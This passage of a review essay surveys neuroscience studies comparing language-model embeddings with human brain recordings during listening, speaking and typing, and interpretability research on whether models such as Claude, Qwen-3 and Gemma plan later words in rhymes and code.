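Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They found a serious problem in earlier studies, which had assigned scans to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Activity in an fMRI scan resembles activity in the scans just before and after it, whatever the person is reading. A regression can therefore predict activity for the third sentence of a passage well because it was fitted to the second and fourth.

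To measure the effect of this flaw, the researchers built features that represented only which passage a scan came from and how close it was in time to the others. These features contained no information about the words, yet they had a higher brain score than GPT2-XL. When the researchers kept each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set, the order of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, and the middle layers fit best instead of worst.

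They then asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining fit simpler features could explain. For the people who read passages in the scanner, adding the features one at a time gave these results:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
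| Plus grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

The percentages are shares of a small total, because GPT2-XL on its own explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in the scans. Sentence length and position accounted for nearly everything the untrained version explained, so its good score was not evidence that its design resembles the brain's. In the ECoG recordings, a word's position in the sentence explained 82% of what GPT2-XL explained. In the recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

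These findings undercut the 100% figure and the claim about untrained models, but they weaken the later fMRI studies less. Caucheteux and colleagues tested their regressions on held-out, continuous stretches of recording, and Antonello and Huth tested theirs on a separate story, with far more data per person. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that contextual features might matter more in recordings of that size.

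### Signs of a word before the listener hears it

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how Goldstein and colleagues could detect a word 800 milliseconds early even if listeners weren't predicting it. Someone who hears *pine tree* has brain activity related to *pine* just before *tree* begins. Because the two words often occur together, the embedding of *tree* contains some information about *pine*. The regression can use that information to estimate the activity related to *pine*, which makes it look as if the listener had already predicted *tree*.

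Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding is a single number. If the numbers for neighboring words correlate at 0.4, and the number for the current word correlates with brain activity at 0.2, then the number for the next word will correlate with the same activity at 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. With enough data, a correlation of 0.08 is clearly above chance, even though no one has predicted anything.

Schönmann and colleagues first reproduced the original findings in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The embedding of a word predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. They then ran the same analysis with the sound of the audiobook in place of the brain activity. Both signs of prediction still appeared, even though a sound recording can't expect anything. They appeared again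 with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

The earlier precautions didn't solve the problem. Removing repeated word pairs didn't eliminate the effect in the sound recording. The researchers also subtracted from each embedding everything that the previous word's embedding could predict. This eliminated the relation between neighboring embeddings, but the altered embeddings still predicted the earlier sound. As long as a vector identifies a word, the regression can learn which sounds tend to come before that word.

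A second set of recordings fits this account. Twenty-seven people listened to computer-generated speech, in which words blend into each other less than in natural speech. Predictable words had no advantage before they began, either in the sound or in the brain activity. But each person contributed less than a tenth as much data as each Sherlock Holmes listener, which could also explain why the advantage was missing from the brain activity.

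Patients never heard the words that GPT-2 wrongly predicted, but the embeddings of those words may still contain a good deal of information about what the patients had just heard, because the predicted words fit the preceding ones. They probably contain more of this information than the embedding of the surprising word that actually came. The gain that Caucheteux and colleagues found from later words is open to a similar doubt. Words three seconds apart in a story usually concern the same topic, so later words can help the regression describe what the listener is thinking about now. Continuations written by GPT-2 worked nearly as well as the real ones, which fits this explanation.

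Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that people predict, and they consider the evidence from brain responses after a word substantial. They propose a stricter test, in which a model's fit to brain activity before a word would have to exceed what the relations between words can produce. Their own recordings don't pass it, but they think the cleaner signals from ECoG might. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls the false appearance of prediction a "mirage" and urges researchers to add experiments that can establish causes, since even a good encoding model only measures correlations.

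### Prediction within a phrase

While that dispute went on, Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, suspected that listeners predict words better within a constituent, such as a noun phrase, than from one constituent to the next. *Nature Neuroscience* published the study in April 2026 as *Constituent-constrained word prediction during language comprehension*.

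The researchers ran three MEG experiments in Mandarin, with 17 participants in the first and 19 in each of the others. They analyzed responses to morphemes, the smallest units of meaning. The Mandarin for *car price*, for example, is a phrase of two morphemes, one for each English word. Many of the sentences consisted of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. They also took phrases out of their sentences and played them as unconnected lists, keeping each phrase in its original place in the sequence. This let them compare responses to the same phrase with and without a sentence around it.

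Zou and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the surprisal of each morpheme and measured how closely the brain's response followed it. The response followed surprisal more closely within a constituent than at the start of a new one, and the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. The pattern was the same when they added periods to GPT-2's input, so it didn't arise just because the transcript failed to show GPT-2 where sentences ended. They also found the effect in ECoG recordings of patients listening to stories in English, so it isn't limited to Mandarin or to short test sentences.

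Another possibility is that people and GPT-2 expect different things at the start of a constituent. In a cloze test, people's guesses matched GPT-2's surprisal about as well at the start of a phrase as in the middle. The match was weaker at the start of a sentence, but it dropped less than the brain's response did. The weaker match may therefore explain some of the effect at sentence boundaries, but probably not all of it.

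The neuroscience institute in Frankfurt where Zou works explains the result by the limits of working memory (ESI, 2026). Predicting takes effort, and listeners may reduce it by making precise predictions only within the current constituent. The institute concludes that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine, because it makes predictions based on structure.

A language model's next-word predictions can depend on sentence structure too. *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models* (2025) describes a task in which people and models such as ChatGPT saw a single example of words being deleted from a sentence and then had to do the same with another sentence. Both tended to delete a whole constituent, in English and in Chinese. So people and models both seem to use constituents, even without being told about them.

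A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for the first word of a phrase as for the second, and pretraining counts an error at either word in the same way. Listeners, by contrast, seem to make less precise predictions at a phrase boundary. Their weaker response to surprisal there doesn't mean that they stop predicting the next word. A next-word predictor with a poorer memory might behave similarly, because it would retain less of the previous phrase to help it predict the start of the next. Testing models with the kind of memory limits that Oh and Linzen recommend would help to settle this.

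The experiments also measured responses to morphemes that people had already heard, so the earlier ambiguity applies here too. The first morpheme of a phrase may produce a different response because listeners have less to combine it with, rather than because they predicted it less precisely. But unlike the studies of activity before a word, this one doesn't depend on finding an early trace of the word, so Schönmann and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to it in the same form.

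### Grammar, meaning and the order of layers

Another approach is to hold predictability constant. The preprint *Beyond next-word prediction* did this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. People read English word sequences that differed in grammar and meaning but were matched for predictability. An encoding model then related the EEG to GPT2-XL's embeddings.

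The fit was better for sequences with grammatical structure than for those without it. It was worse when the meanings of the words combined into the meaning of a sentence, and it didn't change when the words were only associated with each other. The researchers conclude that the model and the brain represent word associations and some aspects of grammar in similar ways, but represent combined meaning differently. They had matched the sequences for predictability, so a shared sensitivity to likely words can't easily explain these differences. But GPT2-XL dates from 2019, and a newer model might represent combined meaning differently.

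This is evidence about what the two systems represent, but it leaves open whether they go through similar steps. The order of processing is better evidence about the steps. In *The temporal structure of language processing in the human brain* (2024), Goldstein and mostly the same team compared a language model's layers with the timing of brain activity after each word. Earlier layers corresponded to earlier activity, and later layers to later activity. A language model passes each word through its layers in a fixed order, so the finding suggests that the brain transforms a word in a similar sequence.

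The correspondence is more specific than a high brain score, but it could arise without a shared algorithm. GPT-2's early layers mainly represent the individual word, and its later layers use more of the context. Any system that first recognizes a word and then relates it to the rest of the sentence would show a similar order, whether or not it predicted the next word.

Vision researchers had a better way to check such a match, because they already knew much of the sequence of brain areas that process an image and could compare a network's layers with it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that there is no equally well-established sequence for language, and so no agreed standard for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

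## Whether speakers' brains compute with vectors, from 2024

Listeners hear words that someone else has chosen, so recordings of their brains can't show how a speaker gets from a thought to a word. Since 2024, several teams have published brain recordings of people talking or typing. Jaw and tongue movements disturb many kinds of brain recording, so much of this work relies on epilepsy patients who already have electrodes inside their skulls.

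Many of these researchers describe the brain in terms of vectors. For instance, *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024) reports a "vector-based neural code" in a frontal language area. If speakers' brains compute with vectors, people and language models may be alike in how they arrive at words as well as in the words they produce.

### What it would mean to compute with vectors

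Researchers can write the firing rates of two neurons as a list of two numbers, which is a vector. They can do this for any brain doing anything, including a rat's brain as it runs a maze. Neurons also add up their inputs, weighting some more than others, which is roughly the arithmetic inside a language model. In that sense every brain computes with vectors, so we can't learn anything about language from the claim that speakers' brains do.

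The more interesting claim is that directions and distances in brain activity carry meaning. In language models they do, at least approximately. If you take the vector for *king*, subtract *man* and add *woman*, you get a vector near *queen*. The table gives invented firing rates for two neurons in each of two imaginary brains.

| Word | Brain A | Brain B |
|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
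| woman | (2, 7) | (7, 4) |
| king | (6, 3) | (5, 8) |
| queen | (6, 7) | (3, 1) |
| king − man + woman | (6, 7) | (10, 9) |

Every word has its own pattern in both brains, so a computer program could identify the word from the activity in either one. But only brain A always adds 4 to the second neuron's activity when going from a male word to the matching female word, so the sum gives *queen* only in brain A. If brain A learned *duke* as (9, 3), it could work out *duchess* as (9, 7), whereas brain B would have to learn each word separately.

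Even brain A might not use this regularity. It would do so only if other neurons responded to the second neuron's rate, for example when the speaker chooses between *he* and *she*. A direct test would be to raise that rate just before someone mentions a king and see whether they say "queen" instead. The studies below recorded activity without changing it, so they can show at most that a brain is organized like brain A.

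### A hundred hours of conversation

In *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock during their stay in hospital. The patients talked to family, friends and staff about whatever they liked. In about 100 hours of conversation, they spoke 230,238 words and heard 289,971. The analysis used 644 electrodes on the left side of the brain.

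The researchers compared the recordings with Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. They took speech embeddings from the part that processes sound and language embeddings from the part that produces text. Then they tested how well each kind predicted brain activity in conversations that they had not used for fitting.

| Measure | Speaking | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes that speech embeddings predicted | 274 | 186 |
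| Electrodes that language embeddings predicted | 154 | 135 |
| Best fit of language embeddings in a frontal language area | 505 ms before the word | 247 ms after the word began |
| Best fit of speech embeddings | 200 ms before the word (motor areas) | 54 ms after the word began (auditory area) |

The timing is the most useful result. Before speakers said a word, their brains carried information about the word first and about its pronunciation later, the same order as in Levelt's stages. In listeners the order was reversed. Schönmann and colleagues had objected that, in studies of listeners, relationships between neighboring words can look like prediction. That objection is weaker here because neighboring words are related whether people say them or hear them, yet the best fit in the frontal area came about three-quarters of a second earlier, relative to the word, when people were speaking.

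Goldstein, Wang and colleagues also cut each word into 20-millisecond slices. Activity related to all the slices peaked together about 300 milliseconds before the speaker began the word, then peaked for one slice after another as the speakers heard their own voices. If speakers prepared a word's sounds one after another, the peaks before the word should also have come in sequence. Speakers therefore seem to have had the whole word's pronunciation ready before they started it, although the embedding of one slice may also contain information about the others.

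Correlations between predicted and actual activity reached 0.5 for speech embeddings and about 0.25 for language embeddings. The language embeddings therefore accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the signal at any electrode.

Both kinds of embedding still did better than lists of traditional linguistic features, such as parts of speech, grammatical relations, prefixes and suffixes. The researchers take this as support for replacing symbolic models with vector models. But the traditional features left out word meaning. *Cat* and *dog*, used as the subject of the same sentence, would have had identical features but different embeddings. No symbolic theory implies that speakers ignore this difference in meaning, so the comparison favored the embeddings from the start.

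### Speaking and listening compared

A language model uses the same network to read a question and to write the answer. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) investigated how far this is true of people. They used two fMRI scanners to scan both members of a pair at the same time, and had each of 30 pairs discuss ten topics over about half an hour.

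The researchers then predicted each person's brain activity from GPT-2's embeddings of the conversation, using one regression that allowed different weights for speaking and listening and another that required the same weights for both. They attribute 80% of the fit, averaged over 11 brain regions, to shared weights. The shared portion was smallest in the areas most directly involved in hearing and moving the mouth.

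However, speakers also hear themselves, and fMRI is too slow to separate preparing a word from hearing it a moment later. Goldstein, Wang and colleagues saw a second burst of activity about 200 milliseconds after speakers began a word, which they traced to speakers hearing their own voices. Some of the 80% could therefore be the overlap between listening to someone else and listening to oneself. Zada and colleagues removed the effects of sound and pronunciation from their results, but speakers may also process the meaning of their own words as they hear them.

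Conversation also differed from passive listening. The same people had heard a 13-minute story in the scanner, and regressions fitted to the story worked only partly for the conversations. Fitting them to conversations instead improved the average fit by 41% for listening and 49% for speaking. Results from audiobooks and podcasts may therefore not fully apply to people who are talking.

### Single neurons before a word

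Each electrode in the hundred-hour study picked up the combined activity of many neurons. In June 2026, Jing Cai, Ziv Williams and colleagues published recordings of individual neurons in *Nature*. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (2024) had looked for the sounds of planned speech in such recordings, but the new study was mainly about grammar and meaning.

Eight epilepsy patients answered questions in their own words over 14 sessions while tiny electrodes recorded 579 neurons (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks of human speech*). The patients produced 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences. Software labeled each word's part of speech, grammatical relations and depth, which is the number of phrases it sits inside. The researchers then looked for neurons whose firing before a word depended on these labels.

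| What the neuron's firing depended on | Share of neurons | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 9% | 52 |
| Depth in the sentence | 16% | 93 |
| Grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 10% | 58 |
| Both grammar and meaning | 2% | 12 |

The activity that predicted a word peaked about a second before the patient said it. People say two or three words a second in fluent conversation, so the patient would often still have been saying earlier words at that point. It is also hard to explain why a neuron would track how deeply an upcoming word is nested in the sentence if speakers choose each word without any structure in mind for what follows. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) adds that the activity predicted features of the coming speech regardless of the topic.

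Some of this early signal could still come from earlier words, as in the recordings of listeners. The predictions failed when the researchers replaced the sentences with random ones or the words with meaningless substitutes. This shows that the neurons' activity was related to the actual sentences, but the test can't separate the influence of earlier words from any plan for later ones, because swapping the sentences removes both.

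The neurons' responses also depended on context, up to five words back. That covers most of a typical sentence from these patients, whose sentences averaged five and a half words, but it is far less than the thousands of tokens a language model can use. Mass General Research Institute's summary, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, concludes that neurons and language models process language "in similar ways". The study supports a weaker conclusion, that a model's embeddings can partly predict how neurons' responses to a word vary with context.

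### From a sentence to single keystrokes

Typing leaves the jaw and tongue still, so researchers can study it with sensors outside the head. In 2025, Mingfang Zhang, Jean-Rémi King and colleagues at Meta used MEG and EEG to record 35 skilled typists as they typed sentences. Before each word, the recordings contained information about its context, then the word itself, then its syllables, and finally its letters, with each kind of information rising and falling in turn.

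These stages overlapped, so information about one letter was still present when information about the next appeared. This could easily lead to typing the letters in the wrong order. The researchers found that the pattern of activity for a letter changed over time, so a letter about to be typed had a different pattern from one just typed. If the vectors for *t* and *h* were always (1, 0) and (0, 1), having both active would give (1, 1), whichever came first. If each letter's vector changes direction as its turn approaches and passes, the brain can hold several letters at once and keep them in order.

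The typists read each sentence first, then typed it from memory. They didn't have to decide what to say, so the experiment provides evidence about how people turn a known sentence into keystrokes, but not about how they compose one.

*Decoding words during sentence production* (Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to composing sentences. Patients with electrodes on their brains named pictures using six words, then described scenes using the same words. Programs trained on each word's pattern of brain activity in the naming task could detect which word a patient was processing mid-sentence. In the areas that control movement, the words became active in the order in which the patients said them. In frontal language areas, the order depended on the sentence's grammatical structure. People say words one at a time, as a language model produces them, but some parts of the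 brain don't process them in that order.

### The case for a shared population code

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands *John loves Mary* can also understand *Mary loves John*. In their view, the mind has a pattern, *X loves Y*, and can put any name in either slot. This is the symbolic view of language, in which the mind combines discrete symbols according to rules that apply whatever the symbols stand for.

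Nastase and colleagues reject it in their October 2026 article in *Neuron*. They argue that brains and language models both represent sound, grammar and meaning in one population code, and learn it from how people use words. They doubt that the slots are open to anything, since *Tyler loves pancakes* makes sense and *Pancakes love Tyler* doesn't. English speakers also say that something drove a person crazy or bananas, but not sad, although they do say that something made a person sad. It is hard to find a simple rule for this, but a network can learn which words tend to follow *drove*.

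Nastase and colleagues prefer to speak of conventions even where language seems to follow rules. In *The keys to the cabinet were missing*, the verb agrees with *keys* rather than the nearer *cabinet*. The researchers think speakers get this right because they have absorbed a dense set of patterns, rather than a compact rule that would work far outside their experience.

Part of their evidence is that embeddings predict brain activity better than traditional linguistic features do. They also cite the study of a vector-based code, in which three patients with densely packed electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers predicted brain activity for words left out of the fitting, using only each word's position relative to other words in the embedding space. This supports the idea that distances between patterns carry meaning, as in brain A, at least while people listen.

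Someone who thinks the brain uses rules can reply that a population code may be how it implements them, just as voltages in a calculator implement arithmetic. Nastase and colleagues answer that language models differ from symbolic systems in their objectives and operations, not only in what they are made of. A model fits probabilities through continuous changes to vectors and produces a discrete token only at the last step. This answer is stronger for models than for people, because developers chose a model's objective and can inspect all of its operations, while the brain's objective and operations are what the two sides dispute.

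Nastase and colleagues also warn against concluding that a model contains grammar rules just because a researcher can recover grammatical relations from its vectors. The model may not use those relations. The same caution applies to vectors in the brain. Finding a consistent direction from *king* to *queen* in someone's neural activity does not show that the brain gets to *queen* by adding that direction to *king*.

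If grammar and meaning share one code, the same neurons should often carry both, but in Cai's recordings only about 2% did. In *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain*, Sares takes the study as support for the idea that single neurons, not only patterns across many neurons, can represent high-level features of language.

The 2% overlap doesn't by itself show a division of labor. If 16% of neurons responded to depth and 12% to meaning, independently of each other, about 2% would respond to both by chance (0.16 × 0.12). A division of labor would require less overlap than chance predicts, so the result depends on how many neurons responded to meaning. A neuron that responded to depth but only weakly to meaning would also fail the test for meaning and count as purely grammatical, though many weak responses together could carry a lot of information.

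### Who did what to whom

*The dog bit the man* and *The man bit the dog* contain the same words. If a brain represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, it would represent both sentences identically. If *dog* is (3, 1), *man* is (1, 2) and *bit* is (2, 2), the sum is (6, 5) in either order. To tell the sentences apart, the brain must also mark who did the biting. If it added the biter's vector twice, for example, the first sentence would be (9, 6) and the second (7, 7).

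Language models mark word order, and their vectors for the two sentences differ. But an fMRI study in *eLife* suggests that the models organize such meanings differently from people. *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the difference appears when a sentence's meaning depends on word order as well as vocabulary. This agrees with the EEG experiment in which GPT2-XL's fit to brain activity got worse when words combined into a sentence meaning.

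The *eLife* result is a problem for the suggestion by Nastase and colleagues that brains and models have arrived at much the same geometry. It is compatible with the weaker claim that brains use a population code, because two systems can both use vectors and arrange them differently, as brains A and B do. In ordinary stories, the words alone usually make it clear who did what. If a story mentions a man, a dog and a bite, the dog probably bit the man. A model could therefore fit the brain well on a podcast without representing roles as people do.

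Before they can start a sentence, speakers need to know these roles, such as whether the dog or the man did the biting. In *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production*, Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek (2024) had people recall and say sentences in an fMRI scanner. Activity in a left frontal language area reflected who did what in the particular event, beyond what the individual words could explain. The study didn't address whether language models represent roles in a similar way when they write.

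### Neurons in the hippocampus

Some of the most explicit claims about vectors concern the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that neuroscientists mainly associate with memory. Surgeons often place electrodes there to locate the source of seizures, which lets researchers record individual neurons.

Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, investigated how the response to a word changes with the words before it. Their preprint, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, took its hypothesis from the attention step in language models. It proposed that the response to a word is a weighted sum of the usual responses to that word and to the words that give it context:

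r(bank) = c(bank) + a × c(river)

Suppose that the brain's usual response is (4, 4) to *bank*, (0, 10) to *river* and (10, 0) to *money*, and that an earlier word has a weight of 0.3. After *river*, the response to *bank* is (4, 4) + 0.3 × (0, 10) = (4, 7), and after *money* it is (7, 4). In people listening to podcasts, the responses reflected preceding words, and the weights correlated with a language model's attention weights.

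This looks like a shared operation and not just a shared format, so it matters whether the result holds up. Nastase, an advocate of population codes, was impressed by the preprint but asked for more proof. The main worry in Nastase's *Open reviews* (2026) is again the relation between neighboring words, which could make the response to *bank* resemble the response to *river* without any weighted sum. The researchers had tested their results against randomly shuffled words, but shuffling destroys the relation between neighbors, so almost any real story would look different from the shuffled words. Nastase suggested moving whole blocks of words instead, and testing on stories left out of the fitting.

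The correlation with attention weights is harder to explain away, but it also needs careful interpretation. If a model gives more attention to recent words, and traces of recent words are stronger in the brain, the two sets of weights will correlate even if the brain does nothing like attention. Comparing words that are equally far back would be the most convincing test. Nastase also objected to the preprint's claim that the brain works at the level of tokens, since speech arrives as continuous sound and the division into tokens is a fairly arbitrary engineering choice. The published paper has the more cautious title that Nastase proposed, so the revisions may have addressed other criticisms too.

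Zhu and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus and two frontal regions while people listened to podcasts. For 15 kinds of word pair, including gender, number and opposites, neural activity differed between the two words in a consistent direction. For pronouns, the order of steps made no difference, so going from *I* to *we* and then to *us* led to the same pattern of activity as going from *I* to *me* and then to *us*. This is the clearest evidence that directions in human brain activity correspond to differences in meaning.

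The pattern could arise in several ways. The brain may add a fixed vector, but a 2025 abstract from the Society for the Neurobiology of Language describes the change between grammatical forms of nouns and pronouns as a rotation. The brain may also have learned each form separately, with the forms arranged regularly because people use the words in regular ways.

The choice of model also affects the result. In a preprint abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, words with more distant meanings produced more distant patterns in the hippocampus, but only when the researchers measured meaning with contextual embeddings, such as BERT's. With static embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method, the relation was reversed. It was also reversed among words with very similar meanings, even with contextual embeddings. The researchers suggest that the brain keeps similar words apart to avoid confusing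 them. That is plausible, but it means the brain's geometry differs from the model's for the words that are hardest to choose between.

Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* (2026) describes a study in *Cell* in which bilingual people's hippocampal neurons preserved the relations between concepts across two languages. Baylor College of Medicine calls this a "shared semantic geometry", which the brain reads out along different axes for each language. Benjamin Hayden, one of the senior researchers, sees a similarity to multilingual language models but says in Baylor's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* that this "does not mean AI works exactly like the brain".

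Other recordings from the same part of the brain fit the vector account less well. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to that person or place, 97% responded the same way in both stories. These cells behave a little like symbols, because each stands for one thing wherever it appears. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that one group of neurons represents the item, another represents the context, and their joint activity links the two. "Context" in these studies means a whole story or situation, while for Katlowitz and colleagues it means the last few words, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the hippocampus may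 contain both stable, symbol-like cells and cells whose responses shift with every phrase.

Most of this work was on listeners, but a December 2026 study in *Nature Communications* found that hippocampal neurons encode the meaning of words both when people talk and when they listen, according to Balabanova (2026) on the Russian news site Regions. This doesn't show whether speakers need that information to choose their words. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT that, in recordings of patients under general anesthesia, hippocampal neurons went on processing speech and predicting words. An unconscious patient isn't following a conversation or preparing a reply, so neurons can carry information about words that the person is not using to communicate.

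### Why a linear map doesn't show a shared algorithm

Nearly all of these comparisons use a linear encoding model, which predicts brain activity as a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. A good fit shows that the embeddings and the brain activity share information, but it is little evidence of how the language model or the brain obtained that information.

A linear map from a program's vectors to a person's brain activity relates the results of their computations, not the steps. Suppose the person has memorized the plural of every noun, while the program forms plurals by adding a fixed vector to the singular. Both end up with a pattern that identifies the noun and shows that it is plural, so the map could be perfect even though only the program added vectors.

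The regression can also ignore parts of the embedding that don't help predict a neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron responds only to whether a word refers to royalty. An embedding that contains royalty, gender, grammar and many other features will predict that neuron's activity very well, because the regression can set all the other weights to zero. The neuron can be predicted this well without sharing the rest of the embedding's geometry.

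Researchers compute the embeddings for speech from a transcript, which contains the words the speaker finally chose. It doesn't directly represent what the speaker wanted to say before choosing those words, or the words the speaker considered and dropped. If a message exists in the brain half a second before the first word, these regressions can detect only the part that shows up in the wording. They fail to predict most of the brain activity, and the unpredicted activity may be noise, but it may also include the message.

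Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, note the common criticism that this research relates one black box to another. They break the embeddings down into interpretable features, which makes it easier to say what the model and the brain have in common. To find out whether the two also take similar steps, researchers would have to change brain activity along a particular direction and see whether the next word changes as predicted. Surgeons already stimulate the brain during some operations to find the areas a patient needs for speech, but an ordinary stimulating electrode affects thousands of neurons at once, which is far too imprecise to shift activity along a single direction, such as the one from "king" to "queen".

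## What a language model computes before it picks a word, from 2023

Researchers can make precise changes in a language model that surgeons can't make in a brain. They can read every number in the model's vectors, alter some partway through a text, and see how the following words change. This lets them test whether a model that outputs one token at a time also computes anything about later tokens.

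### Later words in earlier vectors

Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J continues with *New York City*. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the later words could be recovered from the vector for *in* by copying it into the same model while it processed an unrelated prompt. With a prompt trained for the purpose, this method predicted the token after the next one correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with about 20% for guesses based only on the preceding token.

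Some of this success may come from fixed expressions such as *New York*. The researchers tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Their method was right 95% of the time when the model's confidence was very high and 26% of the time when it was low. A vector can also contain information about a later word simply because that information helps predict the next one.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something useless for the next token but helpful later. Training can encourage pre-caching because later positions use earlier vectors through attention, so correcting an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions.

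To measure how much this matters, Wu and colleagues trained some models with that influence blocked. In an artificial task, a small model read random numbers and occasionally had to output the sum of the sines of the previous ten. This is much easier if the model computes each sine as it reads the number than if it has to compute all ten at once. When the sum was required one time in ten, the scaled error was 0.016 with ordinary training and 0.97 with the influence blocked. On ordinary text, models the size of GPT-2 did little pre-caching, but it began to matter in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

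Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at some positions will also appear at positions where it isn't. They trained a model on the board game Othello and looked at squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. Weight sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the model's representation of those squares. Information about later tokens can therefore be a by-product of training, and researchers have to change it to find out whether it has any effect.

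### How Claude wrote a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a good test because the last word of a line has to match an earlier sound, and the words before it have to lead up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to generate the line without planning ahead and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

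They trained a second network to break the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them, and they in turn helped raise the score of *rabbit* at the end of that line.

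When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change affected the middle of the line as well as the last word. The *rabbit* features normally also promoted features for comparisons, which made *like* more probable. Without them, the model wrote a line that led naturally to *habit*.

The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. When they suppressed *rabbit* and *habit* and activated a feature for *green* at the line break, the model became likely to end the line with *green*. The same change at other positions had no such effect.

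They then inserted *rabbit* or *green* in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With *green* inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, the model wrote "a timid hare" when they inserted *rabbit*, so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning too.

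Suppressing a word is better evidence of ordinary planning than inserting one, because suppression removes something the model was already using. Insertion shows only that the model can write toward a word researchers put there. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

### Which other models plan

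*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or concept, and that representation must also shape the words leading up to that point. The *rabbit* features meet both conditions.

The Qwen-3 family provides a simple case. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between *a* and *an* before it writes *accountant*. The smallest models always chose *a*, while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the *an* cases right. Suppressing features related to *accountant* made *an* less likely. Strengthening such features in the middle-sized models often corrected their mistakes, so those models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

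Longer plans are less common. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than the best current ones. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for *habit* affected the output only immediately before that word. The model apparently improvised a line that happened to rhyme.

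The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it still had to write an instruction containing that *1*. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature for *1*, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. They found that the model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

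Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report planning much more widely, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's vectors at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to push the model from one to the other:

new vector = old vector + 1.5 × (average for *-ight* − average for *-ing*)

After a line ending in "a bird's wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the altered vector, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the middle of a line led up to its rhyme, the researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with.

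Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker evidence in Qwen-3. Pushing the larger models toward a new rhyme changed the ending about 40% of the time and altered the middle of the line. But the new middle didn't make the new rhyme any easier to predict than the old middle had. Near the end of the second line, the models took the rhyme sound from the first line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. They tested 14 models by putting vectors from a line with one rhyme into a line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then took the first line's rhyme.

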